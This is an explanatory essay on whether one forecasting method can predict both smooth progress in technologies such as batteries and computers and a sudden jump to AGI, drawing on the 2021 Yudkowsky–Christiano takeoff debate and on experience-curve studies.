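# Smooth forecasts for ordinary technologies and sudden jumps in AGI: can one method give both?

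## Where the demand comes from and what it asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including science. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and how suddenly. Gradualists expect AI to improve as most technologies have, without large jumps on the measures people care about, so that slightly weaker systems with slightly smaller effects come before AGI. Their opponents think AGI will be more like the first atomic bomb, which did what no earlier device could do and had very large consequences soon afterwards. Both sides use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

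Forecasters usually predict the price of a battery or the speed of a chip by extending the trend of past years, and this mostly works. Someone who forecasts batteries this way but predicts a sudden jump for AGI is using either two methods or one method that sometimes predicts jumps, and should be able to say what justifies predicting a jump in one case and not the other. Gradualists have a version of the same problem, since some things plainly do jump.

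### The two demands of 2021

Both complaints come from a series of chat logs that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in late 2021 and deliberately left nearly unedited. The main participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had argued for gradualism in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. The two first debated that essay live on 14 September. In MIRI's summary, Christiano held that the basic technology for AGI already existed in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and needed decades of steady scaling, with its effects growing gradually. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that whoever found out would probably take the world by surprise and reach enormous capabilities very quickly.

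The argument went on for weeks. Between 23 September and 2 October, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues wrote the log that contains both demands, and MIRI posted it on 9 December as *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. Besides the two main debaters, the participants were Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, AI safety researchers then at OpenAI and DeepMind; Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; the researcher Carl Shulman; Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

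Christiano made his demand on 28 September, just after Yudkowsky had argued that gradualism fails even for people, because Steve Jobs could not find a successor nearly as good as himself. Christiano thought this an odd place to test the idea, when so many technologies and AI benchmarks more closely resemble future AI progress. Batteries, solar panels, robots, computers and microscopes keep improving at about the expected pace, and this doesn't surprise Yudkowsky every year. Christiano reasoned that Yudkowsky must therefore have some baseline that predicts the coming year will probably be boring. He granted that these fields sometimes break trend, but in many years they don't. Any argument for a jump in AGI must therefore not carry over to the other technologies, or whoever used it would be "getting hammered every boring year for every boring technology". Christiano added that he could not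 tell what Yudkowsky's method was.

Half of an answer already stood on the record. In a chat that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky held on 20 and 21 September (Ajeya Cotra worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy), Yudkowsky had taken up the case of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. For the next three years he would predict the trend like anyone else, he said, because he knew nothing special about it. So his baseline is the ordinary one. What he had not supplied was the condition for leaving it. Christiano asked, in the same chat, whether there were other cases of a predictable deep change overriding a surface trend, or whether AGI was the only one. Yudkowsky answered that things do break above trend, but unpredictably, and that in 2015 he could not have named the game of Go as the next to do so. (DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players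 in March 2016.)

That reply is a large concession, because if nobody can tell beforehand which trends will break, a confident forecast that AI's trend will break needs other support. Yudkowsky claimed to have such support. He said that he expected AGI to be different, and that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would not worry about it so much more than about those. On 29 September he put AGI in a class with natural selection and human beings, though he admitted that the three were too different and too few for proper statistics. Christiano asked why the class did not also include chimpanzees, *Homo erectus* and present-day AI.

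Yudkowsky made the reverse demand on 1 October. Ngo had remarked that gradualism about Steve Jobs is not a central example of the gradualism that informs views on AI. Yudkowsky objected that humans are general intelligences with nearly the same design, and that there are billions of them, far more than there will be AGI projects. If wide gaps at the top of that population are no evidence about AGI, he wrote, then he did not understand the rules by which his opponents applied gradualism to some domains and not to others. A sceptic, he suggested, might suspect them of believing that a coin "always comes up heads on Heady occasions", where an obscure intuitive procedure picks out the Heady occasions and one step of the procedure is to check how the coin landed. Such a rule fits every past toss but cannot be used to forecast one. In the earlier chat he had made much the same complaint about extrapolation,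 arguing that somebody can always find a curve that fits what happened after the event, so "trend lines permit anything".

Christiano did not think he was choosing when to apply his method. He felt he was following a very simple rule, that future progress in a domain will resemble past progress in that domain, future markets will resemble past markets, and so on. Anyone can apply this rule in advance, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint. But it does not settle which past is relevant to AGI. Candidates include the history of AI benchmarks, the history of inventions and, for Yudkowsky, the history of brains.

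On 2 October Soares observed that neither side could use the other's model well. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could not use the gradualist model without getting bad predictions about Steve Jobs, and Christiano and Karnofsky could not use Yudkowsky's without getting bad predictions about startups that promise breakthroughs in physical technology. He was not sure whether this problem was more fundamental than the other difference he saw between them, over whether AGI still needs large insights that nobody has had. Either way, it is a serious defect, because when an intelligent opponent tries to use a forecasting method and gets different answers from its proponent, part of the method has not been stated.

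### How to count a jump

"Jump", "smooth" and "trend" are imprecise words, and some of the disagreement is over how to define them. A metric is a measured quantity whose progress somebody tracks, such as the price of storing a kilowatt-hour or the score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. One invention can affect many metrics, causing a jump in one and barely changing another. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how a small research group collected historical cases of sudden progress. It lists several metrics for the cotton gin, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, injuries to workers, and the value of cotton. The group excluded metrics constructed to contain a jump, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street over the period when her household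 discovered the cheapest shop.

The trend is the metric's past rate of change. AI Impacts treats almost every series as either a straight line or an exponential (growth by a constant percentage) and takes the average rate between two earlier data points. A jump is progress far ahead of that trend, and the group counts it in years. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. That is 200 units of progress, which at the old rate would have needed 100 years. Five years have in fact gone by, so the jump is 95 years:

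(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts records jumps of ten or more years' worth of progress and calls those of a hundred or more large. A sudden gain of a hundred years' worth of progress after a century of stagnation does not count, because AI Impacts subtracts the century that passed, which leaves zero. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

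Measuring jumps in years of progress lets one compare ships with lamps, but it makes the size of a jump depend on how slowly the metric was rising before. If the metric in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same rise to 800 would have been ten years of progress in five, a jump of 5 years, which is too small to record. A field that already moves fast, as AI does, therefore needs a much larger improvement to register a jump.

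The choice of curve matters even more. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate keeps rising. Yudkowsky's worry about trend lines is correct here. The remedy is to choose a family of curves before seeing the result, and AI Impacts more or less did this by using lines and exponentials unless a series was very clearly something else.

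A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. Suppose the metric is at 600 again, but starts rising by 10 units a year instead of 2. The next annual reading is 610, which is five years of progress in one, so it arrives four years early. The second is also about four years early. By the third, under AI Impacts' rules, a faster trend has begun. No single reading comes near the ten-year mark, yet after two decades the metric is at 800 instead of 640. In real cases, jumps and changes of slope often occur together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, came 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed records, and the average rise went from 16 miles per hour a year to 129.

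### Three claims that run together

"AGI will arrive suddenly" can mean that AI capability jumps decades ahead of trend on some sensible metric. It can also mean that progress stays continuous but becomes permanently faster, perhaps because AI has begun to do the research that improves AI. Christiano himself expects something like this. Or it can mean that AI suddenly affects the world, which could happen without either a jump in capability or a lasting change in the pace of progress.

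Steady technical progress can produce a sudden change in impact. Scott Alexander, a blogger who summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), illustrates this with an imagined AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a benchmark result in a third-tier journal, while in the year it goes from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, all of society changes. In the chat that Christiano and colleagues held on 20 and 21 September, Yudkowsky gave the example of an artificial bacterium: somebody with 95% of the technology for making a self-replicating organism does not get 95% of the impact, or even 10%. A large technical jump can also have little impact. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells to an altitude of 42,300 metres, which AI Impacts counts as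 a 227-year jump in the altitude of man-made objects, but the gun did not prevent Germany's defeat that November.

The speakers partly noticed that they were sliding between these claims. Cotra said it was not obvious to her that Yudkowsky expected the technology to be much jumpier than Christiano did, since Yudkowsky had allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for AI to go from subhuman to superhuman. In the same message that contained his demand, Christiano suggested that progress might always be equally lumpy, and that he called this "pretty smooth" while Yudkowsky called it "pretty lumpy". On that reading, they disagree about whether ordinary lumpiness leads to a fast takeoff in the special case of AGI.

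A smooth series of battery prices is evidence about jumps on a metric. Someone who forecasts only a sudden effect can accept that evidence and also forecast smooth AI benchmark charts without contradiction. But they have to explain why AI would cross a threshold with enormous consequences when decades of steady improvement in batteries crossed none. Someone who forecasts a change of slope has to say what will speed up improvement, and roughly when.

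### Four tests

Both demands are for a separating principle, a rule stated in advance for telling which technologies to expect jumps from. Together, they give four tests for any proposed rule.

1. Its holder can state it before the outcome comes in, and clearly enough that a stranger who applies it reaches the same verdict. Heady occasions fail here.

2. It fits ordinary technologies in their uneventful years and also in their rare jumps. If a rule forbids jumps altogether, nuclear weapons refute it, since AI Impacts puts them some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive. If it allows any important technology to jump at any moment, it loses a little credit every uneventful year.

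3. There is independent evidence that AGI falls under it. "General intelligence is different" is only a restatement of the forecast. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Shah put the point as a question: nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics, so what is the counterpart for AGI? He did not see one. Bensinger replied that he was not appealing to mysterious new physics at all but to a known phenomenon, human beings, whose general intelligence had already taken over the world once.

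4. It does not also license countless jumps that never came. Karnofsky's worry about startups belongs here, because many of them had a plausible story about why their own industry was about to be transformed.

The fourth test catches rules that pass the second. A rule can fit the long series of battery prices perfectly and still greatly overrate inventions that existed only as a pitch and so left no data to fit.

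Consistency with past data is not on the list, because it is too easy to achieve. Suppose a rule says that every technology stays on trend until the first AGI, which jumps. This rule fits the record of every battery ever sold, but so does the same rule with "the first fusion reactor" in place of "the first AGI". Past data can't help us choose between the two versions, because both gave the same forecast for every past year. A defender of Yudkowsky can correctly point out that his view of AGI never contradicted his dull forecasts for solar panels. But that does not yet answer Christiano, who was asking why AGI in particular should be the exception, not alleging a contradiction.

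Shah thought gradualists could also begin without a reason for expecting gradual change. He argued that if new discoveries in a great many fields rarely have a large immediate impact, it is fair to guess that something makes this so, even if nobody knows what, and to expect the pattern to continue until some detail about AI counts against it. Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but doubted that it was strong enough to make sudden, high-impact AGI a crazy idea. Shah seems right that one can continue a trend without knowing what sustains it, but this justifies only the default expectation. A gradualist who sets aside Steve Jobs or the atomic bomb as the wrong kind of case has drawn a new boundary, which has to pass the same tests.

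## How progress in batteries, robots and computers is forecast

Shah's default was to assume that a trend will continue until some detail counts against it. Researchers have turned that default into a formula and tested it on dozens of technologies, and both sides of the argument in effect rely on it for ordinary technologies. The forecaster needs little more than a record of past prices, and doesn't need any idea of why the technology got cheaper.

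### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, made his prediction about transistors, but forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what airplanes cost to build, in which the cost depended on how many the factory had already made:

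cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under Wright's formula, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) give 20% as a typical figure in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. Forecasters now apply his formula across many generations of designs.

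The two laws are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose a solar panel gets 10% cheaper every year while cumulative production doubles every three years. The panel then gets 27% cheaper with each doubling, and both laws fit perfectly. In general, if cost falls at rate r and production grows at rate g, Wright's exponent w is r/g. The laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If production began to double every 18 months, the panel would get about 19% cheaper each year under Wright's law, but still only 10% cheaper under Moore's.

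Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and checking its forecast against what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. They found computers unusual only in how fast they improved; beer, for example, follows the same kind of curve much more slowly. Bill Gates, by contrast, had called exponential improvement rare and thought that computers had spoiled people.

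Later studies have not settled which law forecasts better. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again forecasts only slightly better, and when one law misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still call the choice between them an open question. They note that the two forecasts will differ once the growth of solar and wind slows, which it must, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Even then, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts. For solar electricity in 2050, their median forecast is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth.

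The main difference for the argument about AGI is that under Moore's law a technology improves at a constant exponential rate, while under Wright's law improvement should speed up whenever production, or the effort it stands for, starts to grow faster.

### How wrong the forecasts are

A forecast of dull progress is not worth much without an estimate of its error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

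log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and K is the typical size of a shock. The shocks are permanent. If a bad year leaves a battery 10% more expensive than expected, every later forecast rises by 10%, because the price has no tendency to return to its old trend.

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The average squared error, in log cost, is then

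K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets stands for the new shocks, one for each year of waiting. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster measured the slope from only m years, and an error in the slope costs more the further one projects it. (A forecaster who also has to estimate K from those m years multiplies the whole by (m−1)/(m−3).)

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of past prices, each up to 20 years ahead and based on six years of earlier prices. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They corrected for this by letting a fraction of each shock, 0.63, carry over into the following year. They chose 0.63 to fit the data, but this single value worked for all 20 horizons. At the longest horizons,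 progress was a bit slower than forecast more often than it was faster.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged this from the complete data series, which a forecaster halfway through one would not have had. This mild use of hindsight favors the method in their test and makes steady improvement look somewhat more dependable than it is.

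The formula's forecast for solar panels, made in advance, can now be checked against actual costs. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, so the formula's median forecast for 2023 was about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 cost at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, well inside the error band. More elaborate methods have done worse. The large simulations of the economy and climate that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses substantially overestimated the future cost of renewables. Forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. This record is a good reason to distrust detailed explanations of why a technology is about to leave its trend.

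### A battery forecast for 2035

None of the 66 series covers batteries, so batteries are a fair new case. Colin McKerracher of BloombergNEF, a research firm that surveys battery prices every year, reports that the average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. The natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.174 a year, which means packs got about 16% cheaper each year on average. Ten more years at that rate would bring the price to about $19.

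The error band needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also fluctuate more, and that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. For batteries this comes to 0.15, the same as for solar panels. With 15 yearly changes and a horizon of ten years, the bracket in the formula is 10 + 100/15, or 16.7, and the typical error is 0.15 × √16.7, or 0.62. The correction for runs of good and bad years raises it to 0.83. A 95% band extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, which is a factor of about five. The same calculation for shorter horizons gives:

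| Year | Median price per kWh | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $91 | $67 to $123 |
| 2030 | $45 | $17 to $124 |
| 2035 | $19 | $4 to $97 |

The method predicts the direction of battery prices with more certainty than the size of the change. It gives batteries only about a 2% chance of costing more in 2035 than in 2025, yet the top of the 2035 band is some 26 times the bottom. A longer record wouldn't narrow the band much. Our World in Data's *Price of lithium-ion battery cells* covers 1991 to 2024, drawing partly on historical work by Ziegler and Trancik. If forecasters had that many years of data for packs, with the same K, the factor of five would shrink only to about 4.3, because most of the error comes from shocks that haven't happened yet.

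Battery prices have recently varied around the 16% trend in an ordinary way, with BloombergNEF reporting falls of 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives average pack prices of $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024. (The percentages are slightly larger than the prices imply, probably because the firm restates earlier years for inflation.) BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall, which came despite higher metal prices, to factory overcapacity, fierce competition and a shift to a cheaper battery chemistry. The firm expects a fall of only 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). That is well above the table's median of $91 but still comfortably inside the band. A few years this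 slow aren't enough to tell a change in the trend from chance variation.

A rise in price doesn't refute the method either. With these values, battery packs should become more expensive in about one year out of eight, and they did in 2022, when the price of lithium rose sharply. Solar panel prices had also risen shortly before Nagy and colleagues wrote, and industry experts correctly judged the rise to be a temporary aberration.

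AI Impacts counts progress as a jump if it is at least ten years ahead of trend. For battery packs to meet that threshold in 2026, their price would have to fall to about $16, the level predicted by the trend for 2036. That is eleven standard deviations from the forecast. Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that shocks follow a bell curve, so it gives such a jump a probability of practically zero and, taken literally, would also rule out the atomic bomb.

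The bell curve must therefore be wrong for extreme events, even though it works for ordinary ones. Farmer and Lafond looked for evidence that extreme shocks were more common than the bell curve predicts, and found little. But the thousands of hindcasts overlap heavily, and the 53 series contain only about 1,000 yearly prices in total. If a typical technology jumps once in several thousand years of data, a sample this small will probably contain no jumps. The hindcasts are therefore consistent with rare jumps, but they don't support the idea that jumps are common.

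### Why the curves are smooth

The results of invention are surprisingly regular, given that invention is unpredictable almost by definition. McNerney and colleagues explain this regularity with a model that extends earlier work by John Muth.

Muth's version has one component, with a cost between 0 and 1. An inventor draws a new cost at random and keeps it if it is lower than the present one. If the present cost is c, the chance of success is also c, so improvements become harder to find as the cost falls. Each success halves the cost on average. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), so halving it again takes about as many attempts as the inventor has already made. This average falls smoothly, but in a single run the cost stays flat for long stretches and then drops sharply.

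McNerney and colleagues give the technology many components that depend on one another. A change to a car's engine, say, may force changes to the gearbox and the cooling. In their model, changing one component means drawing new costs for a cluster of d components, the chosen one included, and the inventor keeps the change only if the cluster as a whole gets cheaper. The larger d is, the more draws have to turn out well at the same time. In the long run,

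cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γd is 1, doubling the attempts halves the cost. If it is 3, doubling them leaves about 80% of the cost, which is the typical figure for real products. The total number of components has no effect on this long-run rate. What slows progress is how many others each component drags along with it.

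How steadily a technology's cost falls depends on how many components account for most of it. Halving the cost of one component lowers the total by 0.5% if the cost is spread evenly over 100 components, but by 45% if that component makes up 90% of the cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four components that improved equally slowly came to make up most of the cost, and the total fell steadily. In another, a single highly connected component improved more slowly than the rest and came to dominate the cost. The total then fell in rare, large drops separated by long pauses, like Muth's staircase.

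The metric also averages across different types of battery pack. The price of packs for stationary storage, such as those that back up power grids, fell 45% in 2025 to $70 per kilowatt-hour, according to ESS News' *BNEF: Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh*. At the usual rate, that drop would take more than three years. The average price across all packs fell 8%.

This model explains how random search can produce regular curves, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. McNerney and colleagues propose ways to test it against real designs but don't carry them out. The model also assumes that inventors search at random within a design whose connections never change, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better.

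### What would break the pattern

In the model, cost falls as the number of attempts grows, and it falls by a fixed percentage every year only if attempts grow exponentially. Nagy and colleagues found that production does grow exponentially, but nothing guarantees that it will continue to. If attempts start to grow faster, for example because the technology helps to improve itself, cost falls by a larger percentage each year.

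A jump would instead need a bottleneck that holds back the whole technology until somebody removes it. People who expect a jump in AGI could therefore claim that AI's progress depends on one missing component, or very few, and that most of what engineers now improve matters little by comparison. That claim would be clear enough to debate before the outcome is known. The model doesn't show whether AI's progress depends on so few components.

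The cost of wind power shows a change of slope that forecasters can predict. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind and solar electricity into parts and forecast each part separately. The costs of solar panels and of installing them have both been falling by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have been getting 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades, probably because bigger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off at around $35. When they withheld the most recent data and forecast it from the rest, their forecasts agreed with the withheld data.

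Christiano asked whether there were other cases of a predictable deep change overriding a surface trend. This looks like one, though it will take decades to confirm. The change is a gradual slowdown, but the forecasters departed from the overall trend for a reason they could state beforehand and that anyone can check against the cost records. An argument for an exception in AI would be much stronger if it rested on a reason like that.

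Emerging technologies are harder to forecast, because estimates of how fast their costs fall with production are scarce and very uncertain. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) consider cost falls of 15%, 20% and 25% per doubling of production for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. After five doublings, 44% of the original cost remains at the 15% rate and 24% at the 25% rate. The forecaster must also decide whether making either of the two main types of electrolyser lowers the cost of the other, and whether Chinese and Western manufacturers learn from each other's production. They find that reasonable answers lead to widely different cost paths. They also warn that costs do not always fall as production grows, since nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, with South Korea as a partial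 exception.

For something nobody has built yet, m in the error formula is zero, so the error is infinite. The method can extend the trends of existing AI systems, but it can't show whether AGI is a further point on those trends or a new technology with no record.

### Robots and computers

Robots are the weakest of Christiano's examples. None of Farmer and Lafond's 66 series covers them, and a good one would be hard to construct. A kilowatt-hour is the same thing today as in 1950, so electricity prices are comparable across decades. Farmer and Lafond give the television set as a bad case, because sets got so much better while their prices fell, and a robot is surely worse. If a new robot arm costs as much as an old one but can see what it is picking up, a price series won't show the improvement. Nagy and colleagues accepted a series only if its unit kept the same function and it ran for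 ten years without gaps. Christiano may well be right that robots improve at about the expected pace, but this is an observer's impression and has not had the kind of test that forecasts for solar panels have passed.

Computers have the opposite problem, a record so long that it includes a failure of the method. The trend was very steady for decades after 1970. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* lists 2,300 transistors for Intel's first processor, released in 1971, and 42 million for its Pentium 4, released in 2000. That works out to a doubling about every two years. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by almost 40% a year for nearly four decades.

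The economist William Nordhaus went back much further in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which estimates that computing has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people did it by hand. He finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical calculators. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), estimates that computing improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the war, and has improved by a factor of one trillion to five trillion since 1900.

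A forecaster in 1940 with Nordhaus's figures and Farmer and Lafond's formula would have started from a factor of ten in a century, which is a little over 2% a year. The forecast for 2000 would have been a fourfold improvement, with a 95% band from about 1.5 to 11. The actual improvement was at least a hundred-billion-fold. The band was far too narrow to include it because the formula was applied to a long period of slow, steady progress.

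Gradualists can point out that Nordhaus lists no second major break among his main findings, even though engineers at Bell Labs built the first MOSFET, the kind of transistor in almost every chip since, in 1959. The MOSFET seems to have contributed to the existing rate of progress without changing it. The wartime break was itself a change in the rate of progress, and Nordhaus's summary figures don't show whether it began with a jump. But anyone who extrapolated from computing's past would have missed that break, the most important change in two centuries, despite being right in nearly every year.

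## The view that AI will follow the same smooth rule

Extrapolation alone would have missed the wartime break in computing, so a gradualist needs some reason to think that AI isn't about to have a similar break. Christiano's reason is the number of people working on AI. In the September 2021 chats, he said that it generally takes a lot of work to make anything valuable, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. He also said that larger returns attract more workers, which he called a slightly weaker fact about sociology.

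If both are true, small ideas with huge effects should be rare in any field where many people are looking for them, because somebody will already have found the easy gains. Small fields can still jump, which is how Christiano explained AlphaGo. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until DeepMind put a large team on the problem, and even then he thought the jump was only a few years' worth of progress. He expected progress in AI to become less jumpy as the field grew. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before AGI. He said that a leap in spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him toward Yudkowsky's view.

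Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of many independent improvements, each typically varying by as much as its average size. With 25 improvements, the yearly total varies by about 20%, and with 2,500 it varies by about 2%. But progress is this steady only if no single improvement is enormous. If one idea in ten thousand is worth more than all the others together, the main effect of adding workers is that somebody finds it sooner.

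Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky about AI takeoff in 2008, reached a similar forecast by arguing that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that most of its value comes from many small improvements and little from single large insights. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor, since *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, but his argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on that. His argument covers small fields as well as large ones, so a jump in a tiny field is some evidence against Hanson but not against Christiano.

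A commenter on the published debate doubted that crowds make progress smooth, and suggested that fields where progress is already smooth attract crowds. A field full of small, profitable improvements draws many workers because ordinary people can contribute and get paid for it, while a field with only a few large discoveries left stays small. On this account, the size of the AI industry shows that small improvements are available today, but it is only weak evidence that no large one remains to be found. I don't see a good gradualist answer to this, except that a large industry also pays people to look for the large discovery.

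### The Wright brothers

In 1903 two bicycle makers with little money built the first airplane, which looks like the kind of event Christiano considers rare. He replied that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry as airplanes improved. Few people had worked on airplanes because the first ones were worth so little.

Bensinger asked whether the brothers had known a "secret" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, an important truth that few others have found. The alternative was that plenty of people could see roughly where the discovery lay, and left it alone because it wouldn't make them rich. Karnofsky thought that Thiel's own record might help to decide how common secrets are. Thiel had been a phenomenal investor, but Karnofsky didn't think any of his many startups in physical technology had come close to their founders' visions. (SpaceX,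 which Thiel's fund backed early, is a case one could argue about.)

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that this alone didn't separate his view from Christiano's. He said gradualism about AGI also requires that AGI cost something like $100 billion, that several groups spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buy much of the benefit. He said that sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough, and that core research teams often don't work well beyond about 50. He also didn't think the Wrights' earlier prototypes were slightly worse airplanes that flew, but 80% slower.

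Soares suggested that the two sides disagree about which point in the history of aviation matches AI today. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks a future AI may become generally intelligent without a precedent, just as the Wright Flyer flew without one. Christiano thinks AI's equivalent of the Flyer was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and that engineers are now doing the kind of slow work that led from Kitty Hawk to commercial airlines. If Soares is right, the history of aviation can't settle the argument, because both sides accept the same account of it.

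### Where a field ends

The same commenter found a more serious problem. The crowded-field principle gives different forecasts depending on where one draws the boundary of the field. Heavier-than-air flight was nearly empty in 1903, but flight in general was fairly crowded because it included balloons and airships. Suppose a small group builds AGI by some new method, "Technology X". A gradualist could say afterwards that the jump fits the theory because AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't. This would be another Heady occasion, because the boundary would be drawn after the outcome was known.

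Another commenter answered that a narrower boundary predictably makes progress look jumpier, because the subfields of a broad field average out. The forecaster should therefore choose a field as large as the effect in question. A startup can overturn a niche, but anything that could rival the rest of the world's output should be measured on a scale of trillions of dollars, where single startups have hardly registered. The critic said this made a lot of sense, but asked how to weight the subfields when averaging them. The Manhattan Project may have been a small jump in military technology as a whole, even though its own subfield had an outsized effect.

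Christiano's reply relies less on boundaries. He argues that new approaches usually start out worse than what they will replace, then improve faster and overtake it. Nobody pays attention to a small area until that happens, but people notice and invest in a large one well before the crossover, so a forecaster can estimate where two continuous curves will meet. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers and early automobiles, and he expected the same if something replaced deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI depends. One defender of this view said that an outside observer should be able to identify Technology X at least three years before it transformed the world.

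A critic pointed out that crude automobiles existed for years with almost no effect on the market for horses before automobiles destroyed it, so those early years would have been little comfort to someone who had invested in horses. Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes a slower one, but he thought this usually produced continuous progress. For algorithms, he roughly guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, and smoother improvement accounts for the other 90%.

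This reply is better than redrawing the boundary because it can be tested. An important technology whose first working version already beat everything else would count against it, and the first atomic bomb did beat everything else in energy per weight. The reply also depends on somebody seeing the early versions. Christiano allowed that a private project might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so that its gradual progress would look like a jump to outsiders, though he believed this was becoming less common.

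### Four years before one

*Takeoff Speeds* turns the forecast into a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts quotes a companion forecast that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

Even in the "slow" scenario, doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above the roughly 3% that Christiano took as the present rate. By "slow" he meant that AI will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. In the opposing view, the world at that point still looks much as it did in 2018, but somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

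Christiano set out the case for expecting a slow takeoff in a short post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. He thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. For each proposed cause of a jump, he then asked what the worse version would do. He argued that if AGI will improve itself, a worse AI will improve itself more slowly before that, and that before anybody trains a powerful model, somebody else will train a poorer one.

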